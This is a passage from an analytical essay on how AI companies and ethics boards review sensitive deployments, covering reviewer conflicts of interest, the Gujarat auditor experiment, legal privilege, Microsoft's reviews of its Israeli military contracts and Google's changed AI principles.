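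The evidence for Axon's 2019 decision is stronger, because board members confirmed it while resigning in protest, when they had little reason to flatter the company. They said that Axon had kept face recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, and backed legislation to control licence plate readers.

Some reviews narrow a release without refusing it. In August 2025 Microsoft offered Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to selected customers in a private preview rather than a full launch on its cloud service. Çıtak (2025), citing The Verge, wrote in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* that this followed "ugly" findings from a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had rushed the testing and release of a model from the Chinese company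 DeepSeek. The difference in treatment may reflect what the testers found, or how much Nadella wanted each model.

Microsoft also describes a category of "unsupported uses" in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. These are foreseeable uses that it did not design or evaluate a system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. Such advice may prevent harm, but it won't appear in any count of refusals, and customers may be free to ignore it.

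### Why the known cases give no failure rate

The failures became public in unusual ways. Axon's board members resigned together and published a statement. Murati's testimony came out because Musk sued. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's standard agreement not to criticise the company, a refusal he said put about $1.7 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI later said it would release former employees from such agreements. Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues approached declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. Employees who stay silent could have seen worse failures, or reviews that worked well.

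Successful refusals usually leave even less trace. Customers don't want to publicize that a supplier turned them down, and the reviewers' work produces no visible result. Microsoft has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019 but has described only a few refusals in any detail.

The effect on the public record is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the share of bad uses that a company fails to stop, *f* the chance that such a failure becomes public, and *s* the chance that a successful refusal does. Among the cases the public hears about, the odds of failure to success are

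m / (1 − m) × f / s

Here are two invented companies, each with 20 requests that it should refuse.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests stopped | 16 | 4 |
| Bad requests that went ahead | 4 | 16 |
| Chance that a refusal becomes public | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that a failure becomes public | 50% | 5% |
| Refusals the public hears about, on average | 0.8 | 2 |
| Failures the public hears about, on average | 2 | 0.8 |
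| Failures as a share of the public cases | 71% | 29% |
| Real failure rate | 20% | 80% |

The careful company looks much worse than the careless one. Nobody knows *f* or *s* for any real company, so we can't calculate a failure rate from news stories. For consumer products and police equipment, journalists and users probably find failures more easily than refusals, which makes company boards look worse than they are. With secret customers the bias could be the opposite, because a company can announce a refusal it is proud of while the harm from a use it approved stays classified.

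Failures are also more likely to become public when managers ignore or bypass a board than when the board wrongly approves something. Board members who are ignored or bypassed have a reason to speak out, as nine did at Axon. If Axon's board had instead voted 12 to 0 for a harmful product, no member would have resigned, and the sale would have looked like any other from outside.

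## Who can influence the reviewers, and who can check them?

When a board approves a harmful product, outsiders can hardly tell whether its members made an honest mistake or wanted to please the company. Reviewers have a conflict of interest when the outcome of a review could affect their finances or careers. Many still decide well, but reviewers who share a conflict will usually lean the same way, towards approval.

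Most research on conflicts of interest in ethics boards relies on asking board members about them. The best evidence of how a conflict affects a reviewer's findings comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Board members with ties to companies

In 2005 Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues surveyed 893 board members at 100 academic institutions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*, 36% of those who answered had had at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year, such as research funding, consulting fees, shares or a seat on its board. More than 85% said such relationships did not influence their colleagues' decisions. A third said their institution had no formal process for disclosing financial ties, or that they did not know of one.

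A tie to a drug company matters most when the member reviews a study that affects that company. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* reports the survey's finding that members had told their boards about only two thirds of these relationships, and that nearly a third of the members with conflicts had taken part in the review anyway.

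The Harvard Gazette (2009) reports the last figure differently, saying that a third of all respondents had voted at least once on a study in which they had an interest. That seems too high, because only 36% had any company tie in the previous year. More than nine in ten of those members would have had to cast such a vote, unless many were remembering earlier years. If the first version is right, at most about 12% of all members (a third of 36%) took part despite a conflict, and probably fewer, since many ties never lead to a conflict.

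Campbell's group later asked board chairs the same kind of question. Every chair who had dealt with a member's conflict in the past year said that no conflicted member had voted. The chairs were describing one year, and the members may have had a longer period in mind, which could explain part of the gap. But chairs can exclude only members whose ties they know about, and members had not disclosed a third of their ties. Campbell thought many chairs had "no clue" about what went on.

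Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014 (*Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members*, 2015). Of the 493 review board members who responded from research-intensive medical schools and teaching hospitals, about a third still had a relationship with industry, The Rheumatologist reported. The share who thought a colleague had failed to disclose a tie properly in the past year fell from 10.8% to 6.7%. Fewer members felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study. *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reported that some still voted on studies in which they may have had a conflict, which breaks federal regulations.

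Over nine years, institutions got better at disclosure, but the ties stayed about as common. Campbell said in 2006 that nobody could eliminate these ties, because scientists need companies' money and companies need academic hospitals to test their products. The surveys measure how common conflicts are, but they don't compare the decisions of members with and without conflicts. Their only evidence about how conflicts affect decisions is members' opinions of each other.

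A conflict of interest can also arise without a payment. The same case study on environmental research describes a committee at the Massachusetts health department that protects the confidentiality of the state's cancer registry. If that committee also reviewed studies of what causes cancer, it would be judging research whose results might force the department to act.

### Boards that sponsors pay

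Commercial review boards get their income from the sponsors of the studies they review, although GAO calls them "independent". They reviewed nearly half of all research on investigational drugs in 2021, about twice their share in 2012. University boards reviewed most of this research until 2020. Private equity firms have invested in commercial boards, and mergers have produced two large groups, WCG and Advarra. The government's preference for one board per study will probably send commercial boards more work, since they have more experience reviewing for many hospitals at once.

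Critics worry that a board that earns more by reviewing more studies has a reason to be quick and agreeable. In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, a 2006 debate, Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliot argue that commercial boards have a fundamental conflict of interest. They note that the share of clinical trials in academic settings fell from 63% in 1994 to 26% in 2004, so sponsors' commercial interests mattered more than before. The other side replies that there are "absolutely no data" linking a board's profit status to its independence or quality, and that commercial boards do as well as many academic ones or better, judging by accreditation and regulators' actions.

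Twenty years later, there still seems to be no study showing whether commercial boards are more lenient. A fair comparison would need a validated measure of how well boards protect people, which nobody has yet. GAO's undercover test doesn't settle the question, because the investigators sent their proposal for a fictitious device only to commercial boards, and university boards also approved flawed studies when Goldman and Katz tested them.

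University boards can also have business reasons to approve. *Members of the Same Club* quotes an interviewee from a US board who said that drug companies "will throw more research at you" if you have a good record, so faster reviews bring in more studies. This interviewee believed that everyone benefits as long as the quality of review doesn't suffer, but others were more wary. Institutions may also set up their own contract research organisations with separate boards, which lets researchers choose where to submit. A hospital that earns money from hosting trials has a financial interest in approvals, much as a commercial board does, though its board members may feel this less directly because they have other jobs.

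### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures its emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. A team of auditors had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate over inaccurate reports.

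But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably made numbers up. The regulator did not trust the reports and mostly gave them a token review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put a random half of them under new rules:

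- the experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
- a central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- a technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks, without warning anyone;
- from the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

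Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to look suspicious than a perfect score. Under the new system, the figure was about 6%, a drop of 23 percentage points. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, polluted less.

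Some auditors worked for plants under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A company that counts on hiring honest reviewers is relying on a safeguard that did not work in Gujarat.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own in the second year. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only where the chance of an audit was reasonably high. If that holds elsewhere, paying reviewers well without checking their work would achieve little.

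Unlike these auditors, who know when they write down a false reading, a company reviewer who approves a bad contract has usually persuaded themselves that it is acceptable. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, may be a closer comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on an agency where two teams rated the same complex debt securities. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their ratings predicted later downgrades. This suggests that distance from sales can improve judgement even within a single company, though the finding is observational and the teams may have differed in other ways.

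### Which parts a company could copy

The central office could fairly easily assign cases at random among its qualified reviewers, so that a sales team could never count on getting the most lenient one. At present, the first person to assess a case at Microsoft may be close to the people who want it to go ahead, because the Responsible AI Champs sit inside product and sales teams. Microsoft says about 30% of the Sensitive Use cases in the latest year came from members of this network who build custom systems for customers. They know more about the customer's plans than anyone at headquarters, but they will also have to deal with a disappointed customer if the answer is no. A company could still get the facts from them and have someone else make the recommendation.

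A common pool is harder to copy. A company can pay its reviewers from a central budget and leave sales out of their bonuses, but the money still comes from the company. To match the Gujarat arrangement, several AI companies would have to pay into one fund, and an outside body would have to assign the reviewers. The fixed fee is easier to copy. It paid auditors enough to do the work properly, and the equivalent for a reviewer is enough hours per case to talk to the customer and ask for documents.

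Repeating a sample of the reviews is probably the most useful part to copy, and a company could start next month. Take the invented reviewer from earlier, who approves 346 of 400 requests in a year, 4 of them bad. Suppose an outsider re-examines a random 20% of the approvals, or about 69 files. The chance that at least one of the 4 bad approvals is in the sample is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Whether the outsider then spots the problem depends on how independent they are:

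| Who repeats the review | Chance of spotting a bad approval in the sample | Chance of catching at least one of the four in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who never misses | 100% | 59% |
| Someone who misses 20%, independently | 80% | 50% |
| Someone who misses 20%, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 40% | 28% |

The last row describes a second reviewer who is as careful as the first but has read the same file and had the same training, and so may make the same mistakes. The agency in Gujarat avoided this problem by taking its own measurements from the same chimney.

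A company has no way to pay reviewers for accuracy. The nearest substitute, a bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer, would reward people for guessing what a colleague will think and make them more likely to make the same errors. A company could more safely reward things that someone can check, such as whether the reviewer asked to see a legal opinion that the customer had mentioned.

The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because the reports went to a regulator that could shut them down. A company's reviewers report to managers, who may want the contract. Better incentives would make the reviewers' findings more truthful, but nobody outside the company would be able to act on them.

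### Pressure on a company's own reviewers

US rules bar members of an ethics board from voting on a study in which they have a conflicting interest, such as shares in the sponsor. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an AI company that adopted the same rule might have no employees eligible to review its deployments.

A reviewer's shares matter more at a smaller company. Suppose a reviewer owns $500,000 of shares and is judging a contract worth $200 million a year, at a company that investors value at 20 times its revenue. The contract would add about $4 billion to the company's value. If the company is worth $500 billion, that is 0.8%, and the reviewer gains about $4,000. If it is worth $5 billion, the same contract adds 80%, and the reviewer gains $400,000. At a giant company, the shares probably influence the reviewer less than ordinary ambition does, but at a start-up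 they could easily be the stronger influence.

The influence of promotion prospects is harder to measure. Reviewers at a large company depend on managers who hear regularly from the sales side and rarely from the people a system might harm. Customers have no reason to thank a reviewer for a refusal. A university board member usually has a main job elsewhere in the institution, so being unpopular on the board may be awkward but is unlikely to harm their career. A full-time company reviewer has more to lose because reviewing is their main job.

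Managers' power to override reviewers can affect even cases that managers never see. A reviewer who has been overridden a few times may stop objecting and settle for approval with conditions, which gets a partial result and avoids a fight. Outsiders would then see very few overrides. When the customer is a government, the company may also have reasons to approve a deployment beyond the contract's value, because the same government regulates the company and buys its other products.

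Reviewers may also fear for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

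The researchers' colleagues can't examine the investigation, so they have to guess whether the company's account or the researchers' is right. An employee who thinks the researchers' account has a one in four chance of being true might reasonably keep quiet about a doubtful contract. That would be bad for the company's reviews even if its account were entirely accurate. The company could reduce the damage by letting someone whom employees trust and managers can't fire look at the evidence.

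Microsoft says it updated its whistleblower policy and process over the past year, partly to cover concerns about AI. It doesn't say how many such concerns employees raised or what happened as a result.

### What boards and companies publish

Federal rules require ethics boards to keep minutes that record votes, the reasons for rejecting a study or requiring changes, and a summary of disputed issues. Inspectors can read these minutes, but the public usually can't, except at some public universities in states with strong open records laws. Even unpublished minutes can expose a bad decision once an investigator obtains them. Coast's minutes, for example, recorded how its board had judged GAO's fictitious device.

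Clinical trials are much easier to find than sensitive AI deployments. In October 2022, the public database ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 21,000 studies recruiting people in the United States. A patient or a journalist can look up a trial, contact the people running it and ask which board approved it. No comparable register lists which police forces or armies use which company's AI, for what, and on what conditions.

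Official registers can mislead. After GAO registered a fictitious review board in 2009, the health department added a disclaimer to its website stating that a board's registration does not mean the department has evaluated the board's competence.

Biosafety committees have had to be more open than ethics boards. The NIH's guidelines have long required institutions to release these committees' minutes to the public on request. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, tested this by asking committees across the United States for their minutes. Many sent little or nothing, and some turned out to have barely met. The rule let an outsider with a modest budget find out which committees were doing their job, though it had not made them open by itself.

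Outsiders can't check how often an AI company's reviewers refuse a deployment. Microsoft publishes more about its reviews than most AI companies, including how many it conducts, but its 2026 report doesn't give the number of refusals, conditional approvals, or cases in which managers overrode the reviewers. The report's two detailed examples of recent Sensitive Use reviews, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health, both ended in a release. No large AI company seems to publish a count of the government uses it has turned down.

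The same report gives detailed results for a different kind of case. Outside researchers and others sent more than 11,000 reports to Microsoft's Security Response Center in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Of those cases, Microsoft classed 28% as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as "not a safety harm", it could not reproduce the problem in 4.5%, and 13% involved harm that came from the AI itself. So the company can publish a year's outcomes as percentages without identifying anyone. Perhaps it does so for security cases because people who report them can go public if they feel ignored, which a rejected customer has little reason to do.

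Microsoft should have most of the records it would need. Under its rules, for example, teams should document the remaining risk and the reasons for going ahead when Microsoft uses another company's AI application.

Outsiders could not learn much about the reviewers' accuracy from refusals alone, because sales staff, like researchers facing an ethics board, may hold back requests they expect to be refused. Overrides would be more informative, because each one is a case in which the reviewers said no and the company went ahead. If reviewers objected to 50 requests and managers overrode 5 of those objections, outsiders would know that managers accepted 90% of them. Managers following the reviewers' advice is one of the three steps that determine whether a company stops a bad use, and the company can count how often it happens without deciding who was right. A figure of zero overrides would be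 hard to interpret, for the reason given above.

Outsiders check much of Microsoft's AI work. Over the latest year, ten firms with general expertise in AI risks helped test its systems, and eight firms and government institutes tested for specific dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. The company also holds certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. The tests cover how a model behaves, and the certificates cover whether the company has proper procedures and follows them. Neither involves an outsider reviewing whether an individual decision, such as one about a police contract, was right. Federal inspections of ethics boards have the same limitation.

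### Legal privilege and the reasons for secrecy

In the United States, a company can keep some of its internal review material private through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers. Courts normally can't order a company to hand over privileged communications, even to someone it has harmed.

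Suppose a man spends a night in jail after a false face match and sues the supplier. If an engineer had warned a product manager in an ordinary email that the software was unsafe for traffic stops, the man's lawyers could probably obtain the email. They probably could not obtain the same warning if the company's lawyers had requested it to advise on legal risk. Privilege would cover the warning but not the underlying facts, so the man's lawyers could still question the engineer under oath about how often the software made mistakes, but they would have trouble finding out whether anyone had told the company not to sell it.

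The protection covers legal advice, not business or ethical advice, so a company can't make an ethics review privileged just by copying in a lawyer. It is weaker in Europe in at least one area, the European Commission's competition investigations. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010, in a case involving the chemicals company Akzo Nobel, that advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not privileged in those investigations.

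It is not publicly known whether AI companies route sensitive reviews through their lawyers for this reason. Legal departments would have good reason to suggest it, since a written warning that managers ignored is among the most damaging documents a company can have in a lawsuit. If reviewers can't get that protection, they may write less down, which would also leave the next reviewer without a useful precedent.

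The best argument for confidentiality is that people criticise a colleague's project more freely when they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper. For a similar reason, most US states keep hospitals' internal reviews of doctors' mistakes out of malpractice trials, which puts patients who sue at some disadvantage. Reviewers may also need protection as individuals, since US health department staff have been threatened over pathogen research.

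Customers have a fair claim to confidentiality too. A hospital that asks Microsoft about an unreleased diagnostic tool does not want its competitors to read the application. Disclosure can also weaken security. A detailed explanation of why a use failed review could help the next applicant describe the same use in a way that passes, and a police force does not want suspects to know exactly what its cameras can do. Some government customers also have classified information that must legally be kept secret.

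These arguments justify withholding names, technical details and what individual reviewers said, but they are much weaker against publishing totals. A statement such as "We refused 12 requests from police forces last year, approved 30 with conditions and overrode our reviewers twice" would not embarrass any customer or reveal any method. The case for secrecy is stronger when the groups are small. If a company has only two intelligence agencies as customers in a country and reports one refusal, each agency will know which one was refused, and a foreign government might be able to guess. The company could instead report a range or combine several years, as statistical offices do when a table would otherwise identify someone.

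Showing the files to an outside checker in confidence would avoid most of these problems, but a company that voluntarily shows privileged documents to an outsider will usually lose the privilege, so a plaintiff could later demand them. The company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to advise against the kind of repeat check that worked in Gujarat, unless the checker reads only the parts of the file that were never privileged.

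## How did Microsoft and Google review their military customers?

Outsiders usually learn how a company judged a military customer only when a leak or protest forces it to explain itself, as happened to Microsoft over its work for the Israeli military and to Google over its work for the Pentagon. Neither company has published its review files, so the evidence comes from their own statements, press reports that draw on leaked documents and unnamed sources, and the account of a researcher who left Google.

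### Microsoft's May 2025 review

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. According to the AP, the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could cross-check with its own targeting systems. After Microsoft employees raised concerns, the company began an internal review and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts.

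Microsoft (2025) announced the result on May 15. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. They also found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. It also would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military, according to Biesecker, Burke and Mednick's *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (2025).

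Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, and the reviewers had not covered either.

Finding no breach is strong evidence of compliance only if the review would probably have detected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially saw a 50% chance that the military was breaking the terms. If the review had a 90% chance of detecting a breach, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall to about 44%. Microsoft published too little about its method for outsiders to know which detection rate was closer to the truth.

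### What The Guardian reported

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

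The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure, it could store the calls of millions, whether or not it suspected them. The most important thing for a reviewer of sensitive uses to know was that Azure let the unit expand its surveillance from suspects to a whole population.

According to the investigation, Microsoft engineers began building a separate area of Azure for Unit 8200 after its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or roughly 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The evidence about what the unit did with the recordings comes from unnamed intelligence sources. Three said the unit had used them to plan air strikes in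 Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft told the reporters that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the ministry with cloud services and AI translation, among other things.

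### The Covington review

On August 15 Microsoft said it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy to investigate "additional and precise allegations" raised by The Guardian. On September 25 Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the unfinished review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had disabled services to a unit within the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

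The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the customer's files. These records could show how much storage the customer used and what Microsoft's staff wrote about the customer. Microsoft has therefore not confirmed that the files were phone calls, or whose calls they were. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* lists this among the questions the case leaves open.

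Some press coverage made the finding sound firmer than it was. An AP article, which SecurityWeek published as *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, reported that Smith had said the review found products being used in violation of the terms of service. Smith's message was more careful, saying that the evidence supported parts of the earlier reporting and that Microsoft was acting to make sure the ministry complied with its terms.

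Microsoft acted on this incomplete evidence and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not said what the ministry replied. Asking the customer to explain is sensible when a company has promised not to read the customer's files. In the undercover test of research ethics boards, the two boards that stopped the fictitious study similarly asked for documents that the applicant could not produce.

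| | May 2025 review | Covington review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | Employees' concerns and press reports | The Guardian's report on one military unit |
| Who carried it out | Microsoft, with an outside firm it did not name | Covington & Burling, with a technical consultancy |
| Evidence Microsoft listed | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
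| Result | No evidence of harm or of a breach of terms | Evidence supporting parts of the report |
| Action | None announced | Microsoft disabled some services |

### Why the two reviews reached different answers

Part of the explanation seems to be whom the reviewers relied on. Arab News, citing The Guardian, reported that the May result rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. Executives at headquarters later worried that those employees had hidden key details of the work with Unit 8200. Some of the engineers on the project had served in the unit. One intelligence source told the reporters that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data were, but that it was "pretty clear" once they heard the unit had run out of space for audio files.

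The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, concludes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the May review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". The claim rests on unnamed sources, though Microsoft's later treatment of its Israeli office is consistent with it. If the claim is right, it also explains why billing records helped, since they show how much storage a customer used regardless of what the account manager discloses.

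The reviewers may also have been answering different questions. In May, Microsoft said its terms banned uses that inflict harm or that affect people in ways the law prohibits. It did not mention a ban on mass surveillance until August. A reviewer in May could have known that the military stored large numbers of phone calls on Azure and still truthfully written that there was no evidence anyone had used Azure to harm people in Gaza.

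Microsoft's explanation is that The Guardian gave it something precise to investigate. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company's privacy commitments kept it from seeing. This explanation is only partly convincing. The AP had reported in February that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, and that the military was using Azure to compile intercepted calls and text messages. So the reviewers in May already had the unit's name and a description of the suspected use. The Guardian added the data's location and volume and the project's history, but some of that came from Microsoft's internal documents, which the company could have read at any time.

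Nobody seems to have stopped Microsoft's project with Unit 8200 at the start. Microsoft had a Sensitive Uses programme in 2021 and has since referred to an existing pre-contract review for national security work, but it has not said whether anyone assessed the Unit 8200 plans under either process. According to internal documents from 2023, the partnership was worth hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so the company had a large financial reason not to ask many questions.

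### What the cut-off changed

The unit had been working with Microsoft's engineers since early 2022, so Microsoft acted more than three years into the project and 50 days after The Guardian's article. Much of the data may already have been moved by then. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeats The Guardian's finding that up to 8,000 terabytes of data was stored in the Dutch data centre and was hastily moved after the August article. Sources said it might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment.

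An Israeli security official told the AP that the cut-off would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

A company's refusal can matter even if the customer finds another supplier. Microsoft no longer provides the service, and the Israeli military had to move a very large archive in a hurry. The digital rights group EFF argued that Google and Amazon, which also serve the Israeli ministry, can no longer pretend that meaningful action is impossible. But the military may end up with suppliers that have less power to object. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* says Amazon and Google are believed to have signed agreements that make it hard for them to cancel services to the Israeli government on their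 own initiative.

In *Israel/Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch called Microsoft's decision about one unit "an important first step" and, with five partner organisations, urged the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how effective its human rights checks were, according to The National.

### The head of Microsoft Israel leaves

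In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli sales and marketing subsidiary, was leaving after four years. Microsoft did not publicly connect his departure with the investigation, but the Israeli business newspaper Globes did. Globes reported that investigators from headquarters had travelled to Israel a few weeks earlier to examine the sales department that dealt with the Ministry of Defense, and had questioned Haimovich about a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

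Globes reported that Microsoft headquarters had examined other military units after cutting off Unit 8200, that several managers in the Israeli subsidiary's governance department had left, and that Microsoft France was temporarily running the Israeli business. Microsoft declined to respond, so the explanation for the departures comes from unnamed sources. EFF welcomed the change but complained that the public should not have to infer the link.

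If Globes's report is correct, the local office was the weak point because its sales depended on the customer it was describing to headquarters. The Responsible AI Champs in Microsoft's sales teams are in a similar position.

### Microsoft's five changes

Microsoft closed the case in June 2026 with a short summary. Covington had finished its work and its factual findings had not changed since September. At Microsoft's request the lawyers had then suggested improvements, and the company announced changes in five areas:

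- its pre-contract review of national security work;
- its oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its policies and how they apply when a project's scope changes or a conflict breaks out;
- guidance for employees on which uses are acceptable and when to refer a question upwards;
- new ways for employees to raise concerns, including a "Trusted Technology Review" section of its reporting portal that accepts anonymous reports.

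Microsoft does not explain what was wrong with the handling of clearances. The likely problem is that an employee with an Israeli clearance might know what a military customer is doing but be legally unable to tell a colleague in the United States. The best-informed staff would then be unable to answer headquarters' questions.

The periodic reviews are meant to catch changes as such projects grow. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that enthusiasm for storing surveillance data from Gaza in the cloud increased after the war began, about two years after the work with Microsoft started. Even a careful reviewer in 2021 could not have assessed uses that developed later.

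The reporting portal may help less. Microsoft employees had been protesting openly about the Israeli contracts for a long time, and the company had fired some of them, so it already knew that staff were worried. It lacked details, which the people closest to Unit 8200 apparently did not volunteer. An anonymous form makes reporting safer for someone who wants to speak, but it doesn't give a salesperson with a valuable customer a reason to report.

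None of the changes involves looking at what customers store, so Microsoft will still depend on business records and on what people tell it. It has not published Covington's report or named the subscriptions it disabled, and the closing summary leaves out the departures in Israel. Lawyers directed both the original internal review and the Covington investigation, so Microsoft can probably claim legal privilege over much of the material.

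### Google removes its list of banned uses

Google's dispute over military work began with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. In 2018 employees signed petitions against it and several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Later that year Google dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

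On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The revised principles instead allow Google to go ahead where it expects the overall benefits to substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. According to former DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles." Turner says this cannot be true, because Hassabis had just announced the changes.

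The reviewer's job has changed a great deal, even if Hassabis meant that Google still weighs harms as seriously as before. The 2018 principles already contained a balancing test for other risky technology, but their list of banned uses required reviewers to reject any proposal for a weapon, and an employee or a journalist could check whether Google had kept its word. Now the reviewer has to estimate the military benefits and the likely harm, which both depend on how the customer will use the system. Two reviewers with different views on a war could reasonably reach opposite answers, and an outsider could not show that either had broken a rule.

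The list had drawbacks too, since it could rule out work that many people would support, such as an interceptor that shoots down missiles aimed at a city, if that counted as a weapon. A case-by-case review can allow such work, but only if the reviewers know roughly what they are approving.

### Google leaves a drone contest

In early 2026 Google submitted a proposal to a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It was among the successful applicants, but on February 11 it told the government it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

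The proposal was specific enough to judge. A commander would say a word such as "left", and the software would turn it into digital instructions for the swarm. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the military purpose was clear. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, in which UAS Vision reprinted the fuller text of the report, says several Google employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

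Google told the government that it was withdrawing for lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that the company evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year, picks those that best fit its resources and technical strengths, and had decided to focus on areas where its models were most effective. The spokesperson did not answer questions about an ethics review. These reasons may be true, and the records show that the withdrawal came after the review but not that the review caused it. The withdrawal is still the best evidence that Google's reviewers can stop a military project, even one that had already got through the first round.

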